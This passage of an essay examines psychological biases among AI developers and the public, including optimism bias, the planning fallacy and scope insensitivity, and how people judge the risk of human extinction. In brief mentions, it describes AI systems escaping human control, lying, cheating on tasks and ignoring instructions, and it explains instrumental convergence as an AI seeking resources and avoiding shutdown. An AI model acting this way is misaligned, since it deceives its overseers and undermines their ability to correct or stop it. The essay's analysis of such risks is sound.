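People who build AI have more influence over its dangers than the public does, and they may have different biases. Andrew Critch, the AI researcher who described colleagues' fear of looking weird, drafted a list of relevant biases in 2018. Critch worried that a team might not realise its system could escape human control, or might realise this but wrongly believe the system was safe. Because many psychology experiments had failed to replicate, Critch looked for biases that had held up well. The list included optimism bias, the illusion of control, escalation of commitment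 and the mere-exposure effect.

Critch suggested that developers may think their own systems are safer than other people's. This form of optimism bias can apply even to extinction, because companies can differ in how likely they are to cause a disaster that would kill everyone. The history of the industry fits the suggestion. Some of OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 because they didn't trust Google to develop powerful AI safely, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 partly to put more emphasis on safety. Each group evidently thought it would be more careful than the company it was worried about, and each could have been right.

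Research on drivers provides some support. Most drivers rate themselves as safer than the typical driver, and a recent preregistered replication with 1,203 people confirmed this. But the effect depends on the task. *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty* (2022) retests a 1999 finding that people tend to rate themselves above average at easy things and below average at hard ones. Controlling an AI more capable than its makers would be very hard, so developers who follow this pattern might think they are worse at it than their rivals, though no published survey seems to have measured this.

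In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer sold lottery tickets to office workers. Those who had chosen their own ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it, compared with $1.96 for those who had received one at random. Langer concluded that choosing made people feel they could influence a random draw, an effect she called the illusion of control.

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, expected to confirm that choosing makes people feel more likely to win a game of chance, but couldn't. They ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, some people picked three numbers from one to six and others received three at random. On a nine-point scale, those who chose rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on average, and the others at 5.45. Choosing also made no difference when the odds were unclear or when people bet real money.

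Klusowski and colleagues point out that Langer's tickets showed different football players, so people who chose may have liked their tickets more. They may also have expected to regret selling a ticket that went on to win. In the few experiments where choosing seemed to matter, some participants already believed that certain options were luckier. Someone who thinks the middle ticket is lucky will take it when they can choose, and will then feel confident because of that belief, not because they chose.

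A different version of the illusion has replicated better. In another 1975 experiment, Langer and Jane Roth had people predict coin tosses and rigged the results. Those who guessed correctly more often at the start thought they were better at predicting. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance* lists a successful online replication, although the effect was smaller than expected. This version is more relevant to AI, because a company whose early models caused little harm might credit its own skill for what was partly luck. Unlike people predicting coin tosses, though, AI developers have some real control over their systems, and they have to judge how much of it will remain as the systems become more capable.

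Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing project because one chose it. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students divided $20 million of research money between two parts of a company. Those who had made an earlier investment themselves and then learned that it had gone badly gave about $13 million to the failing part. Students in the other groups gave about $8 million or $9 million.

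Attempts to replicate escalation of commitment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists a 2021 study in which 365 people showed no escalation and invested more in the more promising projects, and a 2022 study with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's findings. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when they were responsible for the investment and it had lost money. Responsibility may therefore matter in some conditions, but the evidence is too mixed to call the effect robust.

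The evidence closest to AI development comes from two experiments by Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester with managers responsible for new products. They found that having stuck with a failing project affected managers' later decisions differently from having dropped a promising one too soon. An AI company that once abandoned a good idea might therefore behave differently from one that wasted years on a bad one.

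The mere exposure effect is the tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. Critch relied on a 1989 review of 208 experiments and reasoned that developers might come to see a system as safe because they work with it every day. A newer analysis of 81 articles found that liking rises with exposure at first but then falls. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, described a study of younger and older adults that found no such effect for photographs of faces, though it did find a preference for younger faces.

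Even where familiarity increases liking, Critch's argument holds only if people treat what they like as safe. This is plausible because, as Davies and Roy-Stang note, feelings about a technology can influence how dangerous it seems, so the same accident may worry people less if they like the system that caused it. But the photographs and shapes in these experiments gave participants no reason to distrust them. Developers who test an AI system every day also see it lie, cheat on tasks and ignore instructions, which could make them trust it less.

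### Deadlines and incentives

Critch's list leaves out two biases that may be more important for AI companies. One is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. In 1994 Roger Buehler and colleagues asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days but took 56, which was longer than the 49 days they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, found that only 8.5% of more than 16,000 met both their budget and their deadline.

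Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that people judging an AI project's chances may neglect how often similar projects have succeeded. This bias doesn't obviously apply to AI progress, which was faster than forecasters in 2022 expected. It could be more dangerous in safety research, where a late result may come after the system it was meant to control. In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, after both of the team's leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had lost out to new products. So the plan failed at least partly because the company gave it too little priority, and a more realistic deadline wouldn't have fixed that.

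People who use AI daily can misjudge even its immediate effects. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but it made them 19% slower. Afterwards they still thought it had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' mistake about their own speed is still a useful warning.

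Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether it supports a conclusion one wants. Linda Babcock and colleagues tested it in 1995 with a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. They gave pairs of students the same documents, assigned one student to each side, and asked them to predict what a judge would award. When the students learned which side they were on before reading, their predictions differed by about $18,500. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was about $7,000. Having a side seems to have changed how they read the evidence, even though they were paid for accurate predictions.

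AI developers have much more at stake than those students, including salaries, company shares and years of work. But the experimenters assigned the students to sides at random, while developers choose their employers. Some people join AI companies because they think the danger is small, and others because they think it is large and want to reduce it. An outsider therefore can't tell from a developer's opinion alone whether the job influenced it. Researchers who work full-time on AI catastrophe have a similar incentive to think the danger is large.

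### What AI developers say about the danger

Optimism about AI has not kept many researchers in the field from seeing disaster as a real possibility. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. About 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

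A 2025 study by Severin Field suggests that lack of knowledge may partly explain why some AI experts worry less about catastrophic risks. Of 111 experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about these risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to know least about such ideas. They may be less worried because they don't know the arguments, or they may not have read the arguments because they already thought them unconvincing.

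Some of the people closest to AI development are openly alarmed. In January 2025, Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, called the pace of AI development terrifying. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that the world was in peril from AI and other crises. People who resign publicly are not typical employees, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has stayed, and in September 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%.

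Someone who gives those odds and keeps building AI isn't ignoring the danger. The usual justification is that other companies would build it anyway, so it is better for a careful one to lead. That reasoning may be sound, but it is convenient for a company that wants to keep going. It depends on the company being safer than its rivals, and if several companies claim this, at least one of them is wrong.

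## Does concern grow with the number of lives at stake?

People who judge the chance of a catastrophe correctly may still give too little weight to its size. If the scope insensitivity (or scope neglect) found in many experiments extends to disasters, they could accept that AI might kill everyone and still worry about it only slightly more than about a disaster that would kill a million people.

The best-known evidence is a survey from the early 1990s. William Desvousges and colleagues told shoppers in Atlanta that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, which they mistook for water, and that nets over the ponds would save them. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, a second 20,000 and a third 200,000. On average, the three groups offered $80, $78 and $88 for the nets. The median offer was $25 in every group.

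Economists call this kind of survey contingent valuation. They use it to value things that nobody sells, such as clean air or wild birds, by asking people the most they would pay, which is called their willingness to pay. If people offer the same amount however much they get, it is hard to know what their answers measure.

### Why the answers might be flat

Kahneman and colleagues think people respond to a mental image. Shoppers who read about the ponds may picture "an exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in black oil, unable to escape", and offer an amount that reflects how the picture makes them feel. They will probably picture the same bird whether 2,000 birds die or 200,000.

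Kahneman and Jack Knetsch had earlier suggested that people pay for moral satisfaction, the good feeling of having helped, and that the amount they must give to get it depends on the person rather than on how many birds are saved. In a telephone survey, people asked about environmental services in general offered $136 on average. A second group, asked only about preparing for disasters, offered $152, and a third, asked only about rescue equipment and personnel, offered $123. Yet when the first group divided up their $136, they assigned just $14 to rescue equipment.

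Richard Carson, an economist who has designed many such surveys, interprets these numbers differently in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997). He points out that people who heard the words "environmental services" had little reason to think of the disaster preparations that another group heard described at length. Economic theory also predicts that rescue equipment will be worth less to someone who has already paid for other things. And Carson thinks motives are mostly irrelevant, because if people really would pay, it makes no difference to an economist whether they do it to help the birds or to feel good.

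A third explanation, from the economist Glenn Harrison, is that people have a fixed sum in mind for "the environment" and offer that sum no matter which environmental project they are asked about. Published surveys are evidence against a strict version of this. In Carson's examples, Florida anglers offered an average of $0.65 for a plan to manage one kind of fish, while American households offered nearly $700 for large improvements in several national environmental programmes.

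The mental-image explanation has a little independent support. Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich argued in 2004 that people are less sensitive to amounts when their feelings are stirred. FORRT's entry for their paper, *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, lists one replication, with mixed results. In the part that replicated, monetary value mattered less to people when they were receiving music books rather than cash, but the effect explained only about 1% of the variation in their answers.

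### Carson's case against the bird study

Exxon paid for the bird study. After its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the company faced claims for the loss to people who would never visit the coast but cared about it. Contingent valuation was the main way to put a price on that loss, so evidence against the method could save Exxon a lot of money. Carson had worked for the other side, helping to run a survey for the state of Alaska that valued the loss at $2.8 billion.

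His criticisms of the survey don't depend on who paid for it. Shoppers filled in the questionnaire on their own in a mall, many of them were young, and the researchers could explain little of the variation in their answers. The questionnaire also described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population, 20,000 as "less than 1%" and 200,000 as "about 2%". Someone who focused on the percentages would have seen three small effects, and might reasonably have thought them all worth about the same.

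A few people also made very large offers, which can hide a difference between averages. Carson reanalysed a version of the data without the most extreme answers. In that version, offers started at about $47 and rose by $8.50 for each percentage point of the population saved, a statistically significant increase. At that rate, the offer for 200,000 birds would be about $64, roughly a third more money for 100 times as many birds. Offers still did not rise with every increase in the number of birds, and Carson concedes that the study should probably count as evidence of insensitivity.

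In another Exxon-sponsored study, David Schkade and John Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people, who thought aloud as they answered.

| Birds saved | Average offer, shopping malls | Average offer, thinking aloud | Thinking aloud, without the six largest offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $84 | $38 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $62 | $45 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $122 | $61 |

Without the six largest offers, the averages rise at each step, by 58% in total. But Carson removed those offers after seeing the data, and with fewer than 30 people left in each group, a few answers can determine the result.

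Carson also reexamined the claim that started the dispute. Kahneman had reported in the 1980s that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in Muskoka, a small area of the province. Textbooks repeated this as fact, although Kahneman never published a statistical test of it. Carson read the values off Kahneman's graph and found that people offered about 50% more for the whole province. That is more than "slightly", but it still seems very little for protecting fish in all of Ontario's other lakes.

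His main evidence is a list of more than 30 studies, on subjects ranging from Norwegian forests to hospital waiting times. In each, separate groups valued different amounts of something, and people offered significantly more for the larger amount. He found only a handful of studies with no clear difference, and most of those had small samples, confusing questions or hurried interviews. In one case, a pilot survey about toxic chemicals in fish found no difference in how much people valued a partial and a complete information programme, but a clearer version of the survey found one.

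The list shows that people do not always ignore size. It is weaker evidence about how often they ignore it, because of publication bias and because Carson counted any result with less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, a looser standard than usual. Two of the entries are reanalyses of Exxon's own data.

One study on the list suggests another reason why the amounts people offer may not rise with the number at stake. People in Kentucky offered less to preserve all the state's horse farms than to preserve 75% of them, probably because they didn't believe anyone could save every farm. Someone might offer little for a programme to prevent human extinction for the same reason, even if they thought extinction would be the worst thing that could happen.

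### Later tests

Newer surveys haven't settled the dispute. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked people what they would pay to prevent oil spills of four different sizes in Arctic Norway. Their basic analysis didn't clearly show whether the size of the spill affected how much people would pay.

In *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) reanalysed surveys in which each person answers yes or no to a single price, a format economists often regard as the best. The researchers ran 52 tests of whether willingness to pay differed between groups in the expected direction. Between 26% and 73% of the tests passed, depending on how the researchers calculated willingness to pay.

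These pass rates are not specific to scope, because only nine of the 52 tests concerned the size of a policy. Most of the others compared real with hypothetical payments, different payment schedules or different risks to a person's health. On one common measure of willingness to pay, five of the nine scope tests failed to meet even the looser standard that Carson used. So did 15 of the 17 tests about health risks, though 12 of those 17 came from a single study.

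Whitehead and colleagues warn against judging contingent valuation by their results, because researchers might find clearer differences in the same data with better statistical models or more information about the respondents. Yes-or-no answers also provide little information, and some of the samples were small, so researchers can easily miss a real difference. Still, they would rarely have trouble detecting offers that rose in proportion to size.

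### No response or too small a response?

In 1993 a US government advisory panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow said it would distrust any contingent valuation survey that showed "inadequate responsiveness" to scope. Economists still disagree about what counts as adequate. In *On the adequacy of scope test results*, Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) dispute the criteria for adequacy that Desvousges and two co-authors proposed.

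Carson's tests check only whether people offer more money for a larger benefit. He argues that economic theory doesn't say how much more they should offer. That is reasonable for lakes, since a second clean lake nearby may add little to a family's summer. But for catastrophes, the size of the increase matters at least as much as whether there is one. People who would pay only 1% more to prevent eight billion deaths than to prevent eight million would still pass such a test, if the survey were large enough to detect the difference.

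Economists measure how much concern grows with the size of a harm as an elasticity. If a harm becomes k times as large and people are willing to pay k^ε times as much to prevent it, the elasticity is ε. An elasticity of 1 means that people would pay twice as much to prevent twice the harm, and an elasticity of 0 means that they would pay the same amount however large the harm is.

An often-quoted example for human lives comes from drinking water. Chlorine kills dangerous bacteria in water but leaves by-products that may slightly raise the risk of cancer. Mitchell and Carson (1986) developed a survey about this risk for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Carson and Mitchell, in *Public Preferences Towards Environmental Risks* (2000), describe the results from a small town in southern Illinois. According to the figures usually quoted, a risk about 600 times greater raised willingness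 to pay from $3.78 to $15.23, or about fourfold. The elasticity is therefore:

ln 4 / ln 600 ≈ 0.22

Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as a disaster with a million deaths. At an elasticity of 0.22, it would cause only about seven times as much concern (8,000^0.22 ≈ 7).

A government that felt this way would make some terrible choices. Suppose it could prevent either a disaster that was certain to kill one million people or a 10% chance of one that would kill all eight billion, but not both. The second would kill 800 million people on average. But if the government cared only seven times as much about extinction as about a million deaths, it would care only 0.7 times as much about a 10% chance of extinction, so it would save the million.

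The sevenfold figure is an extrapolation, and other studies give very different figures. In a survey about wilderness in the Rocky Mountain states, also sponsored by Exxon, people offered an average of $28.54 to protect one large area, which made up about a tenth of the land, and $78.90 to protect all 57 areas.

| Survey | Increase in size | Increase in average offer | Elasticity | Implied increase for 8,000 times as many deaths |
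|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, shopping malls | 100 times | 1.1 times | 0.02 | 1.2 times |
| Birds, thinking aloud, without the six largest offers | 100 times | 1.6 times | 0.10 | 2.5 times |
| Drinking water | 600 times | 4 times | 0.22 | 7 times |
| Wilderness | about 10 times | 2.8 times | 0.44 | about 50 times |

All four elasticities are well below 1, so in each survey people's offers rose much more slowly than the harm. But we can conclude little about extinction from such surveys. None of them covers a range as wide as 8,000 to one, and the elasticity may change over a wider range. The people in Illinois were also paying to reduce a small risk to their own town, so they may have had trouble understanding tiny probabilities rather than large numbers of deaths. Extinction may also seem different in kind from even a near-extinction, and researchers have tested this possibility by asking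 people about it directly.

Other studies about saving human lives found even weaker responses. In 1996 Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene varied the number of lives saved by a factor of ten and found no effect. Early surveys about food safety also found that people would pay about the same for large and small reductions in risk, though Carson notes that one of them used a short telephone interview.

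### Psychic numbing

Paul Slovic thinks death tolls fail to move people because of how human senses and emotions work. He calls this loss of feeling "psychic numbing". In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), he uses the idea to explain why governments and the public have so often ignored genocide.

The idea comes from research on perception. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner found that whether people notice a change depends on its size relative to what was already there. An extra candle that is obvious in a dark room may go unnoticed in a bright one. In some later experiments, people judged a light to be only twice as bright when it was four times as intense, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. Slovic suggests that people respond to deaths similarly, so the first death matters a great deal to them but the 88th hardly adds to their concern. The biochemist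 Albert Szent-Györgyi described the problem when thinking about nuclear war: "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million."

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, tested whether saving a given number of people seems less valuable when more people are in danger, an effect they called psychophysical numbing. In one experiment, people said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk.

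People seem to have compromised between the proportion and the number of lives saved. If they had cared only about the proportion, it would not have fallen from 60% to 34%.

Proportions can mislead people even when the numbers are small. In another of Slovic's experiments, students rated their support for new airport safety equipment on a scale from 0 to 20. Those who read that it would save 150 lives gave it 10.4 on average, while those who read that it would save 98% of 150 lives gave it 13.6. People easily recognize 98% as a high proportion but have trouble judging whether 150 lives is a lot.

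Attempts to replicate psychophysical numbing have given contradictory results. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization*, repeated two of the 1997 experiments with 4,799 people in Britain and the United States. Both attempts at one experiment found the original effect, but all three attempts at the other found the reverse, with people preferring to save a given number of lives when it was a smaller share of those at risk. The reversals were about as strong as the original effect, so they are hard to dismiss as chance. Ziano and colleagues suggest that the result may depend on factors such as how people compare the options.

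Even if the effect is real, it doesn't clearly reduce concern about extinction. A programme that prevents extinction saves everyone at risk, so people who judge by proportions should find it very attractive. But they might undervalue a programme that only slightly lowers the chance of extinction, because it would seem to do little about such a large problem.

### One victim or many

Numbing means that concern grows more slowly than the number of victims. Some psychologists make the stronger claim that concern can fall as the number of victims grows, an effect they call compassion fade.

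In a study reported in 2005, the Israeli psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people to contribute to a treatment that would save either one sick child or a group of eight, at the same total cost. When people saw names and photographs, they gave more to save the one child than to save all eight. Slovic later reported signs of the same effect with only two children.

Related experiments compare how people respond to a single named person and to statistics. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, participants could donate up to $5 that they had just earned. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read about millions of hungry people in several African countries gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. Researchers call the preference for a specific person the identifiable victim effect,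 and charities have for years cited it as a reason to feature one child on a poster.

The identifiable victim effect has replicated badly. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* records a failed replication of the Rokia study by Maximilian Maier and colleagues in 2024. Knowing the victim's identity explained 0.0% of the variation in their results, and the upper end of the margin of error was only 0.3%. Lee and Feeley had earlier pooled 41 results and found a very weak effect (r = 0.05), which fell to almost zero (r = 0.002) when Maier's team corrected for publication bias.

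The original study also changed several things at once. In *The elusive power of the individual victim*, Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) point out that Rokia came with a photograph, a story and an explanation of how the money would help her, while the appeal for millions consisted of bullet points. They wrote more comparable appeals and tested them in two studies, with 924 and 1,085 Americans. In one study, people read about one poor single mother, five or millions, and said how much of a possible $50 prize they would donate. Neither study found a significant difference between appeals for one person and appeals for many.

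The largest direct test of compassion fade also did not find it. A 2024 preregistered replication of one of the Israeli experiments recruited 2,003 Americans and kept 1,835 after exclusions. Participants imagined that they had earned $5 and could put some of it towards a $500,000 drug that would save either one child or eight. They offered about $3 on average, and the amount did not differ significantly between one child and eight, with or without names and photographs.

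The $5 limit may have hidden some differences, because many people offered all of it. But people offered about the same to save eight children as to save one, which counts against compassion fade and still resembles scope insensitivity. There is therefore little remaining support for the claim that large numbers make people care less, and stronger support for the claim that they don't make people care much more.

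Researchers also disagree about why feelings might weaken as numbers grow. Slovic attributes this to a limited capacity for emotion. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne proposed in 2011 that people hold their feelings back when they expect a large tragedy to overwhelm them. If Cameron and Payne are right, people may be able to care more about very large disasters than they usually do, but avoid doing so because it is painful.

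### When is a flat response a mistake?

People can't always pay in proportion to a harm. A reader commenting on the LessWrong page *scope insensitivity* gives the example of someone who would spend $100 to save ten swans. At the same rate, that person would have to spend $1 million to save 100,000 swans, which is more money than they have. At some point the money is worth more to them for other things, however much they care about swans.

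This is a good reason not to expect an elasticity of 1 in anyone's personal spending. It doesn't explain the bird study, because half of the shoppers offered $25 or less, and most people who can spare $25 for 2,000 birds can spare $30 for 200,000. It also doesn't justify insensitivity to numbers in judgments that involve no personal spending, such as how serious a disaster is or which of two programmes a government should fund with the same money.

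People can also have good reasons to value each additional lake or forest less, since extra ones may add little. Valuing each additional life less is much harder to defend, because the millionth person to die loses as much as the first. Slovic points out that there is even a case for giving large losses more than proportional weight, since they can destroy a whole society as well as the people in it.

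Numbing also makes people's concern depend on how the same deaths are grouped. Suppose someone hears about eight separate disasters that each kill a million people, and reacts equally strongly to each. At an elasticity of 0.22, a single disaster that killed eight million would cause only about 1.6 times as much concern as one of the smaller disasters, so their total concern would be about five times as high for the eight disasters as for the single one. These reactions are inconsistent if concern is supposed to reflect the number of deaths, which is the same in both cases.

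Most people do respond to numbers when they can compare them. When Kogut and Ritov let people choose between helping one of the eight children and helping the other seven, 69% chose the seven. Carson says that when surveys ask the same person to value several amounts, they almost always find that people offer more for larger amounts. Some charities use this in "unit asking", where they ask donors how much they would give to help one person and then how much they would give to help the whole group.

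Critics reply that people in such surveys may just be trying to look consistent by offering more whenever a number goes up. Carson's best counterexample is a survey about Mono Lake in California. People valued the first rise in the water level highly and the second even more, but they put little value on a third, which would have toppled many of the lake's famous rock towers, so they were evidently thinking about what the extra water would do.

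Each shopper in Atlanta read about only one number of birds and its rough share of the population. Those who read about 2,000 birds may have valued saving 200,000 more highly, but nobody asked them to compare the two. The groups' similar answers are therefore poor evidence that shoppers would choose to save 2,000 birds over 200,000 at the same price.

Outside experiments, though, people usually hear about dangers one at a time. A news story about extinction seldom compares it with a disaster that would kill a million people, so readers may be similarly alarmed by both, even if nearly all of them would choose to prevent extinction if they could prevent only one. People who allocate public money have less excuse for treating the two alike, because they can compare them directly.

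## How do people judge human extinction when asked about it directly?

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a comparison that can show whether people think of extinction as just a bigger disaster or as a different kind of disaster. He imagined peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone, and asked whether the difference between the first two is greater than the difference between the last two. Parfit expected most people to say yes. He disagreed, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and humanity might then last for a very long time.

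### Is extinction uniquely bad?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess with 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and students at the University of Oxford. They replaced peace with "no catastrophe" and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which gap was greater. Schubert and colleagues counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they thought that going from 80% to 100% was worse than going from no deaths to 80%.

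Only 23% of the British participants did. Other groups read altered versions of the question. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras, and in another, it made people sterile without killing them. A third version kept the deaths but reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, humanity would have a very long and happy future unless everyone died.

| Version of the question | British public who found extinction uniquely bad | US public who found extinction uniquely bad |
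|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Very long and happy future if anyone survives | 77% | 67% |

Every change raised the share, although the increase for sterility in the US sample was not quite statistically significant. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people usually focus on the victims and forget the future. When nobody dies, or the victims are zebras, the immediate suffering distracts people less.

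They also gave the standard version to people, recruited mainly through effective altruism groups, who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. This group judges extinction very differently from the public, so the two groups could disagree about priorities even if they agreed on every probability.

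The public's answer is not necessarily a mistake. In a world of eight billion people, a catastrophe that kills 80% causes 6.4 billion deaths, and extinction adds another 1.6 billion. If only harm to people who already exist matters, the difference between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% is four times as great as the difference between that catastrophe and extinction. But if the loss of future lives matters too, extinction could be far worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain at least 10¹⁶ people, more than a million times as many as are alive today.

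Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss when happy people never come into existence, and no rule of probability can settle the question. The public also seems unsure. In a separate survey, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

The reminder's effect is the best evidence that people overlook the future when judging extinction. If the British participants had already taken the future into account, a reminder should have made little difference, but it doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. However, the reminder also included information missing from the standard version, that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people. Anyone who had assumed that civilisation would never recover had good reason to think most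 of the harm was already done. Some participants may also have taken the reminder as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted. Even so, half of the British group and most of the American group didn't find extinction uniquely bad.

### Estimates and priorities

The most detailed evidence on what people believe about extinction comes from Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They ran five studies between July 2022 and March 2024, four in the United States and one in China. In the three studies that included the question, 66% to 70% of people said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, 6% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither.

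Americans also rated possible reasons for thinking extinction good or bad. They rated the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die among the strongest reasons for thinking it bad. So people do care about the future when asked about it in a questionnaire, which fits the effect of the reminder in the earlier experiments.

The median American participant put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. The samples were small (185 and 143 people), and the difference was not statistically significant. In both countries, about three-quarters of participants gave a chance of at least 1%. The American median is close to the 6% that experts gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament and well above the superforecasters' 1%.

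People's answers about priorities were less consistent. Of the 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median participant thought the world should spend 11% of its income on this, roughly what it now spends on health care, and guessed that it currently spends 2%.

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve the highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. Among the Americans, 71% set this threshold above their own estimate of the risk, which implies that extinction should not be the highest priority. At least a third of them must therefore have agreed that it should be the highest priority while giving probabilities that implied it shouldn't.

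In a study from March 2024, 251 Americans ranked eight issues by how important they were for society.

| Issue | Average rank (1 = most important) |
|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 |
| Improving education | 3.45 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 |
| Reducing the risk of human extinction | 5.32 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 |
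| Reducing the risk of car crashes | 6.67 |

People disagreed more about where to rank extinction than about any other issue. Some put it near the top and others near the bottom, which its average rank doesn't show.

The 183 Americans in the 2019 survey had seemed to hold the opposite view. When asked to compare funding for work on extinction risk with funding for areas such as education, health care and social security, they leaned towards extinction risk, averaging 5.4 on a scale where 4 meant equally important. The form of the question may explain the difference. People can agree that preventing extinction is very important without giving anything else a lower priority, but in a ranking, they can move it up only by moving health care or poverty down.

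### Two attempts to change people's priorities

In early 2023, before the ranking study, Coleman and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether they could make people give extinction a higher priority. The first, with 1,000 Americans, adapted unit asking, a technique some charities use. Half of the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. They said how likely it would have to be for preventing it to become society's highest priority, then answered the same question about extinction. The other half answered only the extinction question.

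When participants thought about the city first, the median probability they required for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%. This fits the finding that people respond more to numbers when they can compare them. But the two groups gave almost the same answers when they then weighed extinction against healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise the other issue) to +3 (strongly prioritise extinction), the average was 0.64 for those who had considered the city and 0.54 for those who had not.

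In the second experiment, researchers taught half of the 568 American participants to use expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. For example, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth 100 lives on average, so it is better than saving one life for certain. The training took 10 to 15 minutes and included the example of a volcanic eruption that was unlikely but still worth preparing for because it could kill thousands. Of those trained, 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told them to use the method in the rest of the survey.

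The training had no clear effect on the required probability, which was 20% with training and 22% without, or on priorities, which averaged −0.69 with training and −0.68 without. It did lower estimates of the chance of extinction, which were 5% with training and 12% without. Nobody had predicted this effect, but perhaps working through examples of unlikely disasters made smaller numbers seem more natural.

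The required probabilities look very high by expected-value reasoning. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths. Car crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or 120 million in a century at that rate. A government that ranked problems only by expected deaths would put extinction far above car crashes long before the probability of extinction reached 30%.

But priorities should also depend on how much good the money would do. Coleman and colleagues found that 92% of people said humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly, but this doesn't show how much they thought a billion dollars would achieve. Someone may reasonably prefer a hospital that will certainly treat patients to a programme that might have no effect on extinction. They may also believe that people suffering now have a stronger claim to help than people who don't yet exist.

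### Does low priority come from underestimated probability?

These results are evidence against the idea that people give extinction a low priority because they think it is very unlikely. The median American's estimate of the risk was about as high as the experts', yet extinction ranked sixth out of eight issues. When the training cut people's estimates by more than half, the priority they gave extinction did not fall, so raising their estimates may not increase it either.

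But neither experiment tried to raise the estimates. People who came to think extinction was 50% likely might well change their priorities. Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed, but their figures give some reason for doubt. The two experiments used the same scale only two months apart, yet the control groups averaged +0.54 in the first and −0.68 in the second. That difference is about 12 times as large as the effect of asking about the city, so some detail of the surveys or samples evidently mattered much more than either treatment.

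### Percentages and odds

Most people never have to put a number on the chance of human extinction, and the format of the question can greatly affect the number they give. The best evidence comes from a survey of college graduates that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament. Their median estimates were a 5% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

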